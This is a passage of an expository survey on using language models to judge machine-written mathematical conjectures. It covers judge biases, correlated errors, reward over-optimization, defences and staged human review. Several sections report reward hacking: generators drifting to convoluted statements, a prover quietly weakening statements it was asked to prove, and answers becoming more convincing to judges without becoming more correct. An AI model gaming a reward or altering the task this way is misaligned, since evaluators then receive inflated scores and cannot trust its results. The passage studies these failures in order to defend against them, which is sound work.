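| Plain | Start with 196 and keep adding the number to its reversal. A palindrome never appears. | Baseline |
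| Grand | A new and fundamental barrier separates addition from symmetry: the plain version follows | Ambitious language |
| Padded | The plain version, then: "A palindrome, such as 121, reads the same in both directions, unlike 123." | Length |
| Renamed | Let T(n) be n plus its mirror image in decimal digits. Repeatedly applying T to 196 never gives a number equal to its mirror image. | Familiar wording |
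| Popular | The plain version, then: "Nine in ten number theorists consider this important." | Deference to alleged opinion |

The organizer has the judge score 100 conjectures in both plain and grand versions, then score the plain versions again to see how much the average changes between runs. If the average changes by 0.1 points out of ten between the two plain runs but rises by 0.8 with the grand version, the judge is giving higher scores for the grand language. The change in rank matters too, because a bias that raises every score equally doesn't change the ranking.

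### Favouring the same family

Judges also tend to favour text from their own family of models, such as Claude or GPT, although *Judging the Judges* found that the strength of this preference varies. It may be another form of the preference for familiar wording. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that text from a judge's own family was easier for that judge to predict, and that controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since the same underlying quality might make a text both predictable and good.

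In Kambhamettu and colleagues' comparisons, the same Claude model wrote both conjectures in a pair, so a judge's preference for its own model family gave neither one an obvious advantage. That preference would matter if a Claude judge compared a Claude conjecture with one written by a mathematician or by GPT.

To test whether model judges favour their own family, researchers can have models from two families write conjectures from the same seed papers and have both families judge all of them. For example, a Claude judge might give Claude's conjectures an average of 7.0 and GPT's 6.0, while a GPT judge gives both groups 6.4. The judges' margins differ by one point, so at least one judge is biased for or against its own family. Ratings by mathematicians are needed to show which. If a model from a third family then rewrites all the conjectures in one style and the difference between the margins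 disappears, the wording was responsible.

### Similar tastes across models

Kambhamettu and colleagues used three judges from different model families, and all three preferred the graph-guided conjecture, by 17 to 9, 17 to 10 and 16 to 10. Gangloff's two judges also ranked theorems almost identically. This agreement could mean that the judges are right or that they share a bias.

Tasks with known answers can separate the two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine models a classification task and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

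$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if they erred independently. At the same correlation, three judges are worth about 1.7, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6.

Irrelevant changes also tend to mislead different judges on the same prompts. Lukassen and colleagues found that the typed decision models and the 2026 language models changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. A second model may therefore miss the first one's mistake even if it works quite differently.

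The planted theorems and dull variants have known answers, so they can also show how independent a panel of models is. Suppose two judges each get 20 of 100 planted items wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 4. If they are both wrong on 15, their errors correlate at

$$\varphi = \frac{0.15-0.20\times0.20}{0.20\times0.80} \approx 0.69,$$

and together they are worth about 1.2 judges.

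## What happens when a generator is trained or selected to please the judge

A judge's biases do more harm once its scores influence which conjectures get written. For example, a judge that overrates grand language will rank a few grand-sounding conjectures too high. If someone then trains the generator on that judge's scores, most of its next conjectures may sound grand.

The weakest way to optimize conjectures for the judge's approval is to generate n of them and keep the one with the highest score. A stronger method is to send a conjecture back for revision until the judge approves it. The strongest is to train the generator to write more of whatever scored well. Researchers call a learned judge a reward model when its scores are used to train another model. Over-optimization means pushing the judge's score up past the point where true quality stops rising with it.

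### Picking the best of n

Suppose that the judge's scores and the conjectures' true quality both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they correlate at 0.6. A conjecture with score s then has quality

$$q = 0.6\,s + e,$$

where e is a part of the quality that has nothing to do with the score and averages 0. Choosing by score does nothing to e, so the winner's expected quality is 0.6 times its score.

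| Conjectures generated | Top score | Quality of the winner | Quality if 1% of scores are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 1.18 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.00 |

The conjecture that the judge ranks first out of 100 scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its quality is only about 1.5 above average. For 1,000 conjectures the figures are 3.2 and 1.9, so generating ten times as many adds only 0.4 to the quality. The judge's score overstates the quality by 1.0 for 100 conjectures and by 1.3 for 1,000. With a weaker judge, the gain in quality shrinks in proportion to the correlation between score and quality. At 0.34, the best correlation that *A Matter of Interest* found on contest problems written by models, the top conjecture of 100 would be only 0.85 above average in quality.

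In this calculation, generating more conjectures never makes the winner worse, but only because the judge's errors follow a bell curve. Errors are heavy-tailed if very large ones are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. A model judge could easily have heavy-tailed errors if its ratings are reasonable for most conjectures and wildly wrong for a few.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the judge gives one conjecture in a hundred a score of 5 for some reason unrelated to quality. A list of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one such conjecture. If it does, one of them wins, with an average quality of 0, so the winner's expected quality is 0.37 × 1.50, or 0.55. The expected quality peaks at around 25 conjectures. With 1,000, a conjecture with a faulty score almost always wins, and the winner is no better on average than a random pick. If the reason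 for the high scores is itself a defect, such as vagueness, the winner will be worse than a random pick.

An ordinary test of agreement would probably miss this problem. The faulty scores lower the overall correlation only from 0.60 to 0.53, and a test on 50 conjectures has a 60% chance of including no faulty scores.

### The curve that rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far one can optimize against real reward models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then used these to select a language model's answers to everyday instructions or to train the language model itself. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while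 the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

They measured the pressure by how far the outputs had moved from those of the original generator. If the original generator produces output x with probability π₀(x) and the new one with probability π(x), the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

Picking the best of n gives D = ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. With d = √D, the gain in true quality closely followed

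$$R_{\text{best of }n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{training}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimization reduces it. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values), the gain peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, or about 150 candidates, and falls to 0.66 at 60,000 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, allowed higher peaks.

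Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed errors in the reward model can't make quality fall on their own. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For instance, longer answers may usually be better, but only up to a certain length. The same might be true of generality in conjectures, since a broader conjecture is usually more important until it becomes vague or false.

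*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found this curve in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and fitted the same formula to it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the number of ratings matters. They proved that in a simple model, where true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain from M comparisons can't exceed

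$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given request. Past a certain distance, then, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and they raise it very slowly. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed √ln M, which grows by a factor of only 1.4 over that range. If each comparison cost $26, as the PhD students' reviews did, the bill would grow from $15,600 to $7.8 million. For conjectures, p is probably small, because a preference between two statements in topology says little about number theory.

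Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, again used a large model as the standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it, including newer judges that reason before scoring. When generators were trained on judges that score without reasoning, their scores from the large model rose and then fell, as in earlier work. Generators trained on reasoning judges kept earning high scores from the large model, but partly by producing answers that it overrated. GPT-4.1, the judge on a popular benchmark, overrated the same answers.

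The two kinds of judge had agreed with the large model to a fairly similar degree after training, so testing a conjecture judge's agreement on ordinary outputs doesn't show how well it will hold up when a generator is optimized to please it. And when a model supplies the standard of true quality, a continued rise in measured quality may only mean that the generator has learned to mislead both the judge and that model.

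### Revising until the judge approves

*Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes DeepMath-generate, a system that writes research problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. A generator writes a problem and explains why it is good. An evaluator criticizes the problem and the explanation, and the generator revises them until the evaluator approves. GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 play the two roles.

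The evaluator has to check that the problem is sound, at research level and unsolved, and assess whether the explanation makes a convincing case. If the evaluator marks the problem's importance as unclear, the generator can look for a better problem, but it is easier to write a better argument for the same one.

Both prompts also contain the same description of a good problem, which should show deep insight, connect different fields and be extremely simple to state. The generator's prompt therefore includes the criteria that the evaluator is told to apply. One of Chen and Jiang's two problems concerns exotic spheres, which have the overall shape of ordinary spheres but a different notion of smoothness. Its explanation begins "This version is sharply formulated and mathematically sound", which reads like a reply to an earlier objection. The explanation also calls the problem "commendably simple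 to state", although the statement is about the homotopy type of a moduli space of metrics.

The other problem asks, among other things, whether an exotic sphere can be the soul of a larger space that has no negative curvature. The soul is a compact core that determines the shape of the whole space, as a circle does for an endless cylinder. The answer has been yes since 1974, when Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer found an exotic seven-dimensional sphere with no negative curvature. The product of that sphere and a line is a space of the required kind, with the exotic sphere as its soul. The problem also asks which exotic spheres can occur and in how many extra dimensions, and that may well be hard. But the evaluator approved it as a research problem even though one of its main questions can be answered in two lines. The evaluator's prompt included no search results, so it had to rely on memory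 to decide what was known.

Stopping only when the evaluator approves also gives weak problems repeated chances to pass. If the evaluator wrongly approves a weak problem one time in ten, independently each round, 65% of weak problems will have passed after ten rounds. Revisions aimed at the evaluator's objections could raise that share. It would be safer to limit the number of rounds and then give the final statement, without the explanation, to a judge that took no part in the revision. The referee used by Kambhamettu and colleagues already reads only the statement.

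Chen and Jiang asked for five problems in each of 200 research directions and obtained 665. They report that many of these are new to experts and have research value, but they call them "not so exciting" and say that none is comparable to the Poincaré conjecture. They don't say how many problems they mean by "many", how many people checked them, what scale the checkers used or how often the checkers agreed.

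### Training a generator on a judge of citations

Tong and colleagues trained a model called Scientific Judge to pick the more-cited paper in a pair, a task on which they also tested GPT-5.4. They trained it on 720,341 pairs, including 32,182 in mathematics, with a reward of 1 for each correct pick. They then used the judge to train a generator.

Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter judge on mathematics papers from 79.9% to 89.7%, above GPT-5.4's 84.8%. A 4-billion-parameter judge improved from 71.1% to 82.8%.

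Several controls suggest that the judge learned something general. On mathematics papers from 2025, later than any of the training papers, the larger judge's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.5%. A version trained only on computer science papers still improved on mathematics, from 79.9% to 83.3%. Training also raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points when Tong and colleagues compared papers by the same computer scientist, to limit the influence of famous authors, and when they matched papers closely by topic.

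The smaller judge then served as the reward model for a generator called Scientific Thinker. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes eight ideas for a follow-up, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Training makes the generator more likely to write ideas like the winners.

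Tong and colleagues then compared the trained generator's ideas with those of the same model before training, on 200 seed papers. The 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of the comparisons and a 4-billion-parameter version won 76.5%. On seed papers from after the training period, they won 83.0% and 76.0%. Training also raised the larger generator's average win rate against three leading models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, from 30.3% to 54.2%.

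Those three models decided all these comparisons by majority vote, including those involving their own ideas. The results therefore can't show whether training produced better ideas or just ideas that language models prefer. The evaluation also used the same prompt as the training, a question about which of two papers has more citations.

Another result from Tong and colleagues strengthens this doubt. When they used the 4-billion-parameter model as the reward model without training it on citations, the resulting generator still won 73.0% of comparisons with its base model. Its 23-point lead over an even split was almost three quarters of the full method's lead. By the three models' assessment, most of the improvement came from optimizing against an ordinary language model's judgments.

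Tong and colleagues defend their evaluation by reporting that the same three-model vote picked the more-cited paper in 84.4% of pairs of real papers. This is good evidence about papers that people wrote without these judges in mind, but weaker evidence about ideas from a generator trained on a similar judge, where over-optimization would make the judge less accurate. Real abstracts also describe finished work, whereas an idea's abstract can only describe expected results. Tong and colleagues concede that they relied mainly on language models and tested none of the ideas in practice.

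The judge trained on citations produced a better generator than the untrained judge, by 81.5% to 73.0%. The generator's ideas may be better, or the trained judge's preferences may only be closer to those of the three larger models. Having specialists compare 100 pairs of ideas would help to tell which.

### Learning one researcher's taste

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did ask people to judge the results. They trained a separate reward model for each of five raters (two PhD researchers and three language models) rather than assume a single standard. Each rater scored the same 2,000 research ideas, which were written for 400 real requests.

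The reward models picked up differences in taste. On requests set aside for testing, the model trained on the first PhD researcher's ratings ordered 77% of that researcher's pairs correctly, and the second researcher's model got 80% right. A model trained on one researcher's ratings predicted the other's preferences about 75% of the time. Models trained on language models' ratings predicted the researchers' preferences only 46% to 67% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those models also read a literature review and learned from several separate scores. Still, it suggests that a language model's ratings are a poor substitute for a particular person's.

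Gu and colleagues added several protections when they trained the generator. Before scoring, a second model rewrites each idea in neutral language so that persuasive wording doesn't raise its taste score. A third model subtracts up to one point for each of five faults, such as repackaging old work or presenting hoped-for outcomes as results. Two more penalties cover length and format.

One PhD researcher preferred the trained generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. The combined result, 36 of 60, could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. The researchers didn't compare ideas from before and after training, so their verdicts don't show whether the training helped.

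The clearest sign of over-optimization comes from GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three model raters. Gu and colleagues trained one generator without the penalties for the five faults, so its main reward was the score that imitates Terra's preferences. Terra still preferred the full system's ideas by 69 to 7. A reward model that imitates a rater well on ordinary ideas can therefore be a poor guide when used on its own in training. Leaving out the neutral rewriting mattered less. The full system led by 45 to 31, a difference that could be due to chance.

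Light selection pressure had little visible effect. The best of eight ideas from the untrained generator, chosen with the reward model for Terra's taste, lost 60 of 76 comparisons against the full system, the same number as a single idea taken without selection.

### Conjecture generators and their rewards

No published experiment seems to show a conjecture generator learning to exploit a model that judges how interesting or important its conjectures are. The nearest evidence comes from generators that exploited a different reward, based on how hard their statements were for a prover to prove.

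Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a generator and a prover together in Lean. The generator wrote statements meant as stepping stones toward 3,323 target problems. The prover made eight attempts at each statement, and the generator's reward was highest when the prover succeeded rarely but at least once, which was meant to favour statements at the edge of the prover's ability. But over a long run, the generator shifted toward convoluted statements, which also received high rewards. More than 80% of its statements eventually had conclusions of the form "this or that", many of them long, and they no longer helped the prover with the targets. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe the same tendency toward artificially complex theorems that aren't fundamental, and propose rewarding diversity.

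In this case, Bailey and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a third model as a judge. This model, the Guide, scores how relevant each statement is to its target and how cleanly it is written. They multiplied this score by the difficulty reward, so a statement had to do well on both. The share of "this or that" conclusions then stayed close to the share in the target problems. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter prover solved more targets than a model almost a hundred times larger did in four attempts per problem.

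This is mildly encouraging for model judges, because the generator trained against the Guide for a long time without obviously learning to exploit it. The evidence is the number of solved problems, which Lean verifies independently of the Guide's scores. But Bailey and colleagues had first run a long trial, read the generated statements for flaws, and rewritten the Guide's prompt to penalize them. Relevance to a given target is also easier to judge than importance, which has no target.

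A generator trained on a judge's ratings of importance would probably drift toward whatever that judge overrates, such as familiar vocabulary, ambitious framing or a confident tone. Researchers would need ratings from mathematicians to notice this.

### How well the defences work

Adding a second judge that the generator never trained on gives only limited protection. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school mathematics problems without showing its work, judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers. A Llama model's acceptance rate for them rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma model's from 76% to 92%. Even a panel that required three models from different families to agree accepted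 55% of the wrong answers, and training against the whole panel didn't solve the problem.

If the second judge's scores fall while the first judge's rise, the organizer should stop the training. If both judges' scores rise, the conjectures may be better, or the judges may share a weakness.

Zhou found that a much better remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, which reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%. A judge of conjectures can do something similar for truth and novelty by searching for a counterexample and for earlier results before it reads any argument in the conjecture's favour. The remedy doesn't carry over to importance, because there is no answer to work out in advance.

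**Fresh human ratings during training.** New ratings are the most direct defence because they cover the conjectures that the generator writes now, not those it wrote before training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training run of total distance d into k stages, with a new reward model for each, adds

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

to the final quality. With the invented β of 0.25 and d = 4, four stages would raise the gain from 2.6 to 4.0. They didn't test this, and they expect it to fail if the stages become too short. Fresh ratings also do nothing about a prejudice that the raters share.

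The cost depends on how many ratings a reward model needs. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. TIGER's much newer models learned a researcher's taste fairly well from a set of 2,000 rated ideas, some of which were used for testing. At $26 a rating, 2,000 ratings would cost $52,000 per stage. This estimate doesn't account for importance being harder to judge.

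Many training methods limit a generator's drift by subtracting from its reward a penalty that grows with its distance from the original generator. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the generator moved but did not improve quality at the same distance. Liu, Yu and colleagues saw no benefit from such a penalty either. Tong and colleagues used a very small penalty, and Gu and colleagues used none.

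Stopping early is still useful if the organizer knows when to stop. The judge's score keeps rising after the conjectures' quality has peaked, so people need to rate a few conjectures from each stage. A rough guide from the theory of Aouad and colleagues is that the number of candidates to choose among should grow only about as fast as the number of relevant comparisons behind the reward model. Limiting drift also has a drawback for conjectures in particular, since it keeps the generator close to what it would have written anyway.

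Persuasive writing can't change the result of a proof checker or invalidate a verified counterexample. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between approval and accuracy stayed the same. For conjectures, hard checks can remove statements that are false, trivial or already in a library, even if the judge scores them highly.

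The check has to apply to the original statement. *GAR* (2025) trained a prover that could alter a statement while correcting its own work, and the prover learned to make statements easier. By the fourth step, it had changed 74% of them at least once. Penalizing changes kept the rate below 40%, but comparing each proved statement with the original and rejecting any mismatch would be stricter.

How a check enters the reward also matters. TIGER subtracts at most one point for a lack of novelty, so one extra point for taste can offset the penalty for repeating old work. In the method of Bailey and colleagues, a statement that the prover never proves gets no reward, whatever the Guide's score. A known or refuted conjecture should likewise get no reward. The generator would then have no reason to make such conjectures sound important, although it could still exaggerate the importance of dull conjectures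 that are true and new.

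## Dividing the work between models and mathematicians

For an organizer with a batch of generated conjectures, simple computer checks cost almost nothing, a model referee costs up to $3.50 per conjecture, and three reviews by mathematicians cost $78. It makes sense to use them in that order, but only if each stage is limited to the decisions it can be trusted with.

### The order of work

The first job is to remove duplicates. Son and colleagues turned each research problem into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two problems as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.9. This cut 20,835 problems to 14,056. They set the threshold high because problems from one paper share so much background that distinct ones look alike. When two duplicates came from equally good sources, they kept one at random. With conjectures, it is safer to file the other versions under the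 one that advances rather than discard them, since a small change in a hypothesis can make a dull statement interesting.

The next checks look for library theorems that directly settle a conjecture, for routine proofs and for counterexamples. A correct counterexample may show only that the statement is missing an intended hypothesis. Jenne and colleagues had GPT models try to settle 200 conjectures from recent papers, and the models proposed 70 counterexamples. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single vertex. In many cases, a model reviewer judged that the conjecture was probably meant to exclude the example. A verified counterexample should therefore eliminate the statement as written, but the generator should get one chance to add the missing hypothesis.

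Trying to settle a conjecture can cost less than asking a referee about it. The median cost per conjecture in the experiment was $0.97 for the first attempt, $0.41 for the second and $1.71 for the third. Only unresolved conjectures went on to the next attempt. At those prices, attempting all 200 conjectures would cost about $400, or $2 each. The models proposed an answer for 125 of them, and 84% of the answers passed a review by the same model. An organizer could run such attempts first and give the judge the results. However, Nature reports that language models miss many errors in mathematical texts and flag some that don't exist, so a proof or refutation should count as final only after Lean or a mathematician has checked it.

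The model judge then ranks the remaining conjectures. Mathematicians read the top group and a random sample of the rejects. The table lists what each stage may decide.

| Stage | May decide alone | Must leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | That a statement is false, an exact duplicate or an immediate consequence of a library theorem | Whether a near-duplicate or a repaired version is better |
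| Model judge | The order in which people read the conjectures | Whether a conjecture is important, and whether to discard it for good |
| Panel | Which conjectures to pursue | Whether a proof is correct, if a computer can check it |
| Audit of rejects | Whether to loosen the cut or replace the judge | The fate of rejects that nobody sampled |

### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 conjectures survive the automatic checks and that 50 of them are worth pursuing. The judge has an AUROC of 0.76, which is about what Gangloff's judge achieved on the main results of Mathlib files. Suppose also that its scores follow bell curves of equal width for the 50 good conjectures and the other 950. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is then

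$$d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.76) \approx 1.00,$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A cut 0.95 standard deviations above the average of the 950 passes 17% of them, or about 161. It also passes Φ(1.00 − 0.95), or 52%, of the good ones, which is 26. So about 187 conjectures go forward, and the filter loses 24 good ones.

Three reviews for each of the 187 conjectures the panel reads cost about $14,600, compared with $78,000 for reviewing all 1,000. Running one model referee on each of the 1,000 adds at most $3,500. The share of good conjectures rises from 5% in the whole batch to 14% among those the panel reads. Including the model referees, the cost per good conjecture that reaches the panel is about $700, compared with $1,560 if the panel reads the whole batch.

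The AUROC is the least reliable number here, because it comes from proved theorems and no one has measured it on unproved conjectures. A filtered batch may be more like Gangloff's test on results from a single paper, where the AUROC was 0.67. But the $3.50 pays for a current model with search tools, which may do better than Gangloff's judge. The next table shows how the result depends on the judge and the cut.

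| AUROC | Share of the other 950 passed | Go forward | Good ones kept | Good ones lost | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 17% | 180 | 18 | 32 | $14,000 |
| 0.76 | 17% | 187 | 26 | 24 | $14,600 |
| 0.85 | 17% | 196 | 35 | 15 | $15,300 |
| 0.90 | 17% | 202 | 40 | 10 | $15,700 |
| 0.76 | 34% | 359 | 36 | 14 | $28,000 |
| 0.76 | 50% | 517 | 42 | 8 | $40,300 |

Improving the judge from 0.76 to 0.85 saves nine good conjectures for about $700 in extra reviews. Loosening the cut to 34% saves ten for an extra $13,400, or about $1,300 each. Loosening it further to 50% saves only six more, at about $2,100 each.

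Generating a second batch can even cost less than loosening the cut. At the $7 per conjecture that Kambhamettu and colleagues allowed, another 1,000 conjectures with referees and reviews would cost about $25,000 and bring 26 more good ones to the panel, or less than $1,000 each. This works if the organizer only wants a certain number of good conjectures, but the second batch would have the same gaps as the first because the same judge would reject the same kinds of statement.

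A panel also protects against the judge's worst errors. In the earlier example of picking the single best of n conjectures, a few faulty high scores were enough to ruin the choice. Here, if 1% of the 950 get such scores, the panel reads about eight more bad conjectures, which costs about $600.

The panel will also make mistakes. Reviews that judge importance will probably cost more than $26 each. At $100 a review, reviewing the 187 conjectures would cost $56,000, compared with $300,000 for the whole batch. The filter saves the same proportion at either price, but the case for using one is stronger when reviews cost more.

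### Auditing the rejects

The organizer of a real batch doesn't know how many good conjectures the filter rejected, and has to estimate the number from a sample. In the example, 24 of the 813 rejects are good, or about 3%. A random sample of 50 rejects contains about 1.5 good ones on average, and has about a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) of containing none.

Finding no good conjectures in a sample of rejects is therefore weak evidence that the filter works. If a sample of 50 contains none, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of the rejects are good. The filter could still have lost 47 good conjectures, nearly all there were. A sample of 150 would contain more than four good conjectures on average, and would contain none only about 1% of the time, but three reviews of each reject would cost $11,700, almost as much as reviewing the top group. A cheaper plan is to audit 50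 rejects from every batch and combine the results, as long as the judge and the cut stay the same.

The panel shouldn't know which conjectures are rejects, because knowing would lower its expectations. Mixing the 50 rejects in with the 187 other conjectures hides them and brings the total cost, including referees, to about $22,000.

False alarms are a bigger problem in the audit than in the top group because good conjectures are rare among the rejects. If a conjecture that isn't worth pursuing has a 5% chance of impressing the panel, the 50 rejects would produce an average of 2.4 false finds and 1.5 real ones. Before changing the cut, the organizer should have other specialists check each find.

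Sampling mostly from just below the cut is the quickest way to recover some of the lost conjectures. In the example, the 172 conjectures immediately below it hold ten of the 24 lost ones. But a judge may wrongly rank a whole type of conjecture at the very bottom, and only a sample from the full range would reveal that.

### How existing projects divide the work

Several projects already combine model screening with human review, though they start from problems that people wrote. One is *The Problem Is the Problem* (2026), by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, which Kambhamettu and colleagues describe as a system that retrieves open problems from the literature and prioritizes candidates for model attempts and expert review. Model attempts and expert review need different priorities, since the problem a model is most likely to solve may be one that few experts care about.

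OpenConjecture, the dataset of Jenne and colleagues, shows that a model can sort conjectures before any person looks at them, but that it makes mistakes. GPT-5 Mini reads each conjecture with the 20 lines before and after it, then labels it as open, as not a real open conjecture (for example, because it is already proved or only background), or as uncertain. In the snapshot of June 21, 2026, it labelled 3,030 of 3,738 conjectures as open, 689 as not open and 19 as uncertain. Jenne and colleagues then removed 769 of the open ones because their papers weren't primarily classified as mathematics. GPT-5.4 checked the remaining 2,261 and rejected 337, or 15%.

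Two rounds of filtering still left mistakes. Nine of the proofs that the GPT models later proposed for the sample of 200 were of conjectures that a revised or later paper had already settled. A model's label of "open" is therefore good enough to put a conjecture on a list, but somebody should search again before a mathematician spends a week on it.

GPT-5 Mini also scores each conjecture for interest and for viability, meaning how likely it is that someone will solve it soon. Jenne and colleagues didn't use these scores to choose which conjectures to attempt. They drew 200 papers at random and then one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures wouldn't dominate. Because they hadn't selected for high scores, they could test how well viability predicted which conjectures the models would claim to prove. It was a weak predictor, averaging 0.34 for the conjectures that the models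 claimed to prove and 0.26 for those left unresolved, with a lot of overlap between the two groups.

The interest score has not been tested this way. Testing it would require mathematicians to rate a random sample of conjectures, which is the same as an audit.

The largest of these projects screens solutions. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which several copies of a model try to prove a result while another criticizes their attempts. They ran it on about 3,800 open problems that models had extracted from papers in combinatorics and theoretical computer science. The system flagged 485 outputs (13%) as promising.

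A model then audited some of these against two conditions. The source paper had to support the problem as the system understood it, and the proof had to be substantially correct. If either condition failed or remained in doubt, the result was negative. The audit also recorded how complete the solution was, how serious and fixable its faults were, and how urgently a person should look at it. A record like this is more useful than a single score because a mathematician can start with, say, complete solutions that have one fixable gap.

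Based partly on model assessments, Zámečník and colleagues estimate that the system solved about 214 problems. They are stricter about the 420 problems from STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The system flagged 41 outputs for these, but they count only four problems as solved, all confirmed by authors of the source papers. For two, those authors checked only the main idea.

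It is sensible to ask the source's authors to judge, since the team says its own expertise doesn't cover all the fields involved. Generated conjectures have no such authors, but many have a seed paper, whose authors are an obvious choice. At least one other person should read each conjecture, in case the seed paper's authors favour extensions of their own theorems.

Nobody systematically reviewed the 3,315 outputs that Bolzano didn't flag, and Zámečník and colleagues note that the screening may have missed useful ones. Checking a random sample would put an upper limit on how many. If mathematicians read 100 of these outputs and found no solution, they could be 95% confident that the screening had missed fewer than about 98 in total. That is still large compared with 214, so the sample might need to be larger.

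*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for proofs in Banach space theory (a branch of analysis) that keeps separate records of human review. When a solution goes to human reviewers, it leaves the active folder and gets its own recorded outcome, such as verified or rejected. The project also tracks problems that turned out not to be open, and lists 140 whose answers were already in the literature and 116 whose answers the literature implied. Similar counts for conjectures would be useful because they would show what proportion of a generator's output a literature search removes before anyone has to judge its importance.

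*ProofCouncil* (2026) took its problems from mathematicians instead of a model. Its team asked every member of the mathematics department at ETH Zurich for open problems that they wanted an AI system to attempt, then asked the people who had posed the problems for feedback on the system's responses. No model had to judge whether a problem was interesting, because each one came from someone who wanted the answer. Two responses correctly solved easier versions of the problems, which the people who posed them were well placed to notice. This arrangement avoids most of the difficulties of using a model as a judge, but it gives up the questions a generator can produce that nobody in the department would have thought of.

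*FrontierMath Erdős* also relies on human choice, made by a single curator. The selection includes many problems without a prize and leaves out some with large prizes, so the curator didn't simply adopt Erdős's valuations. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. A single expert can choose problems quickly and consistently, but the selection will reflect that person's interests.

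People wrote the problems in all these projects, so none of the projects tests the riskiest step in the staged procedure. In that step, a model sets aside four fifths of a batch of machine-written conjectures, and people never see most of those it set aside.

### Who loses

A filter makes more mistakes on some kinds of conjecture than on others. Suppose ten of the 50 good conjectures in the worked example belong to a young field, and the judge scores everything in that field half a standard deviation too low. About three of the ten would then reach the panel, instead of five. The overall figures would hardly change, so the organizer wouldn't notice.

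A small random audit probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. In Jenne and colleagues' sample of 200 conjectures, seven areas of mathematics, including logic, category theory and algebraic topology, contributed only one conjecture each. If a field makes up 0.5% of the rejects, a random audit of 50 has a 78% chance of including nothing from it. The organizer should therefore oversample small fields.

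A more direct remedy is to rank conjectures within each field and send the top 19% of each to the panel. A penalty that applies equally to a whole field then has no effect, because it doesn't change the order within the field. But if one field's conjectures really are worse in this batch, the panel still reviews the same proportion of them. A compromise is to fill most of the places from the overall ranking and reserve a few for each field.

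Odd statements are harder to protect because they may not belong to any field. Some never get written. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that their graph method favours extensions of known theorems and work already connected by citations, so it may underrepresent unexpected phenomena and links between distant areas. A judge that looks for the closest known result will find little to compare such a conjecture with. It may call the conjecture unmotivated, and if the conjecture links two areas, a specialist in one of them may agree.

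One way to give these conjectures a chance is to reserve some places in the expert review for those on which the models disagree. If one model rates a conjecture 9 for importance and another rates it 3, the average of 6 will usually leave it below the cutoff. Some disagreements are factual, such as when only one model has found an earlier proof, and can be settled by another search. Others come from random variation and disappear when each model rates the conjecture again. An expert's time is well spent on the disagreements about importance that remain after these checks.

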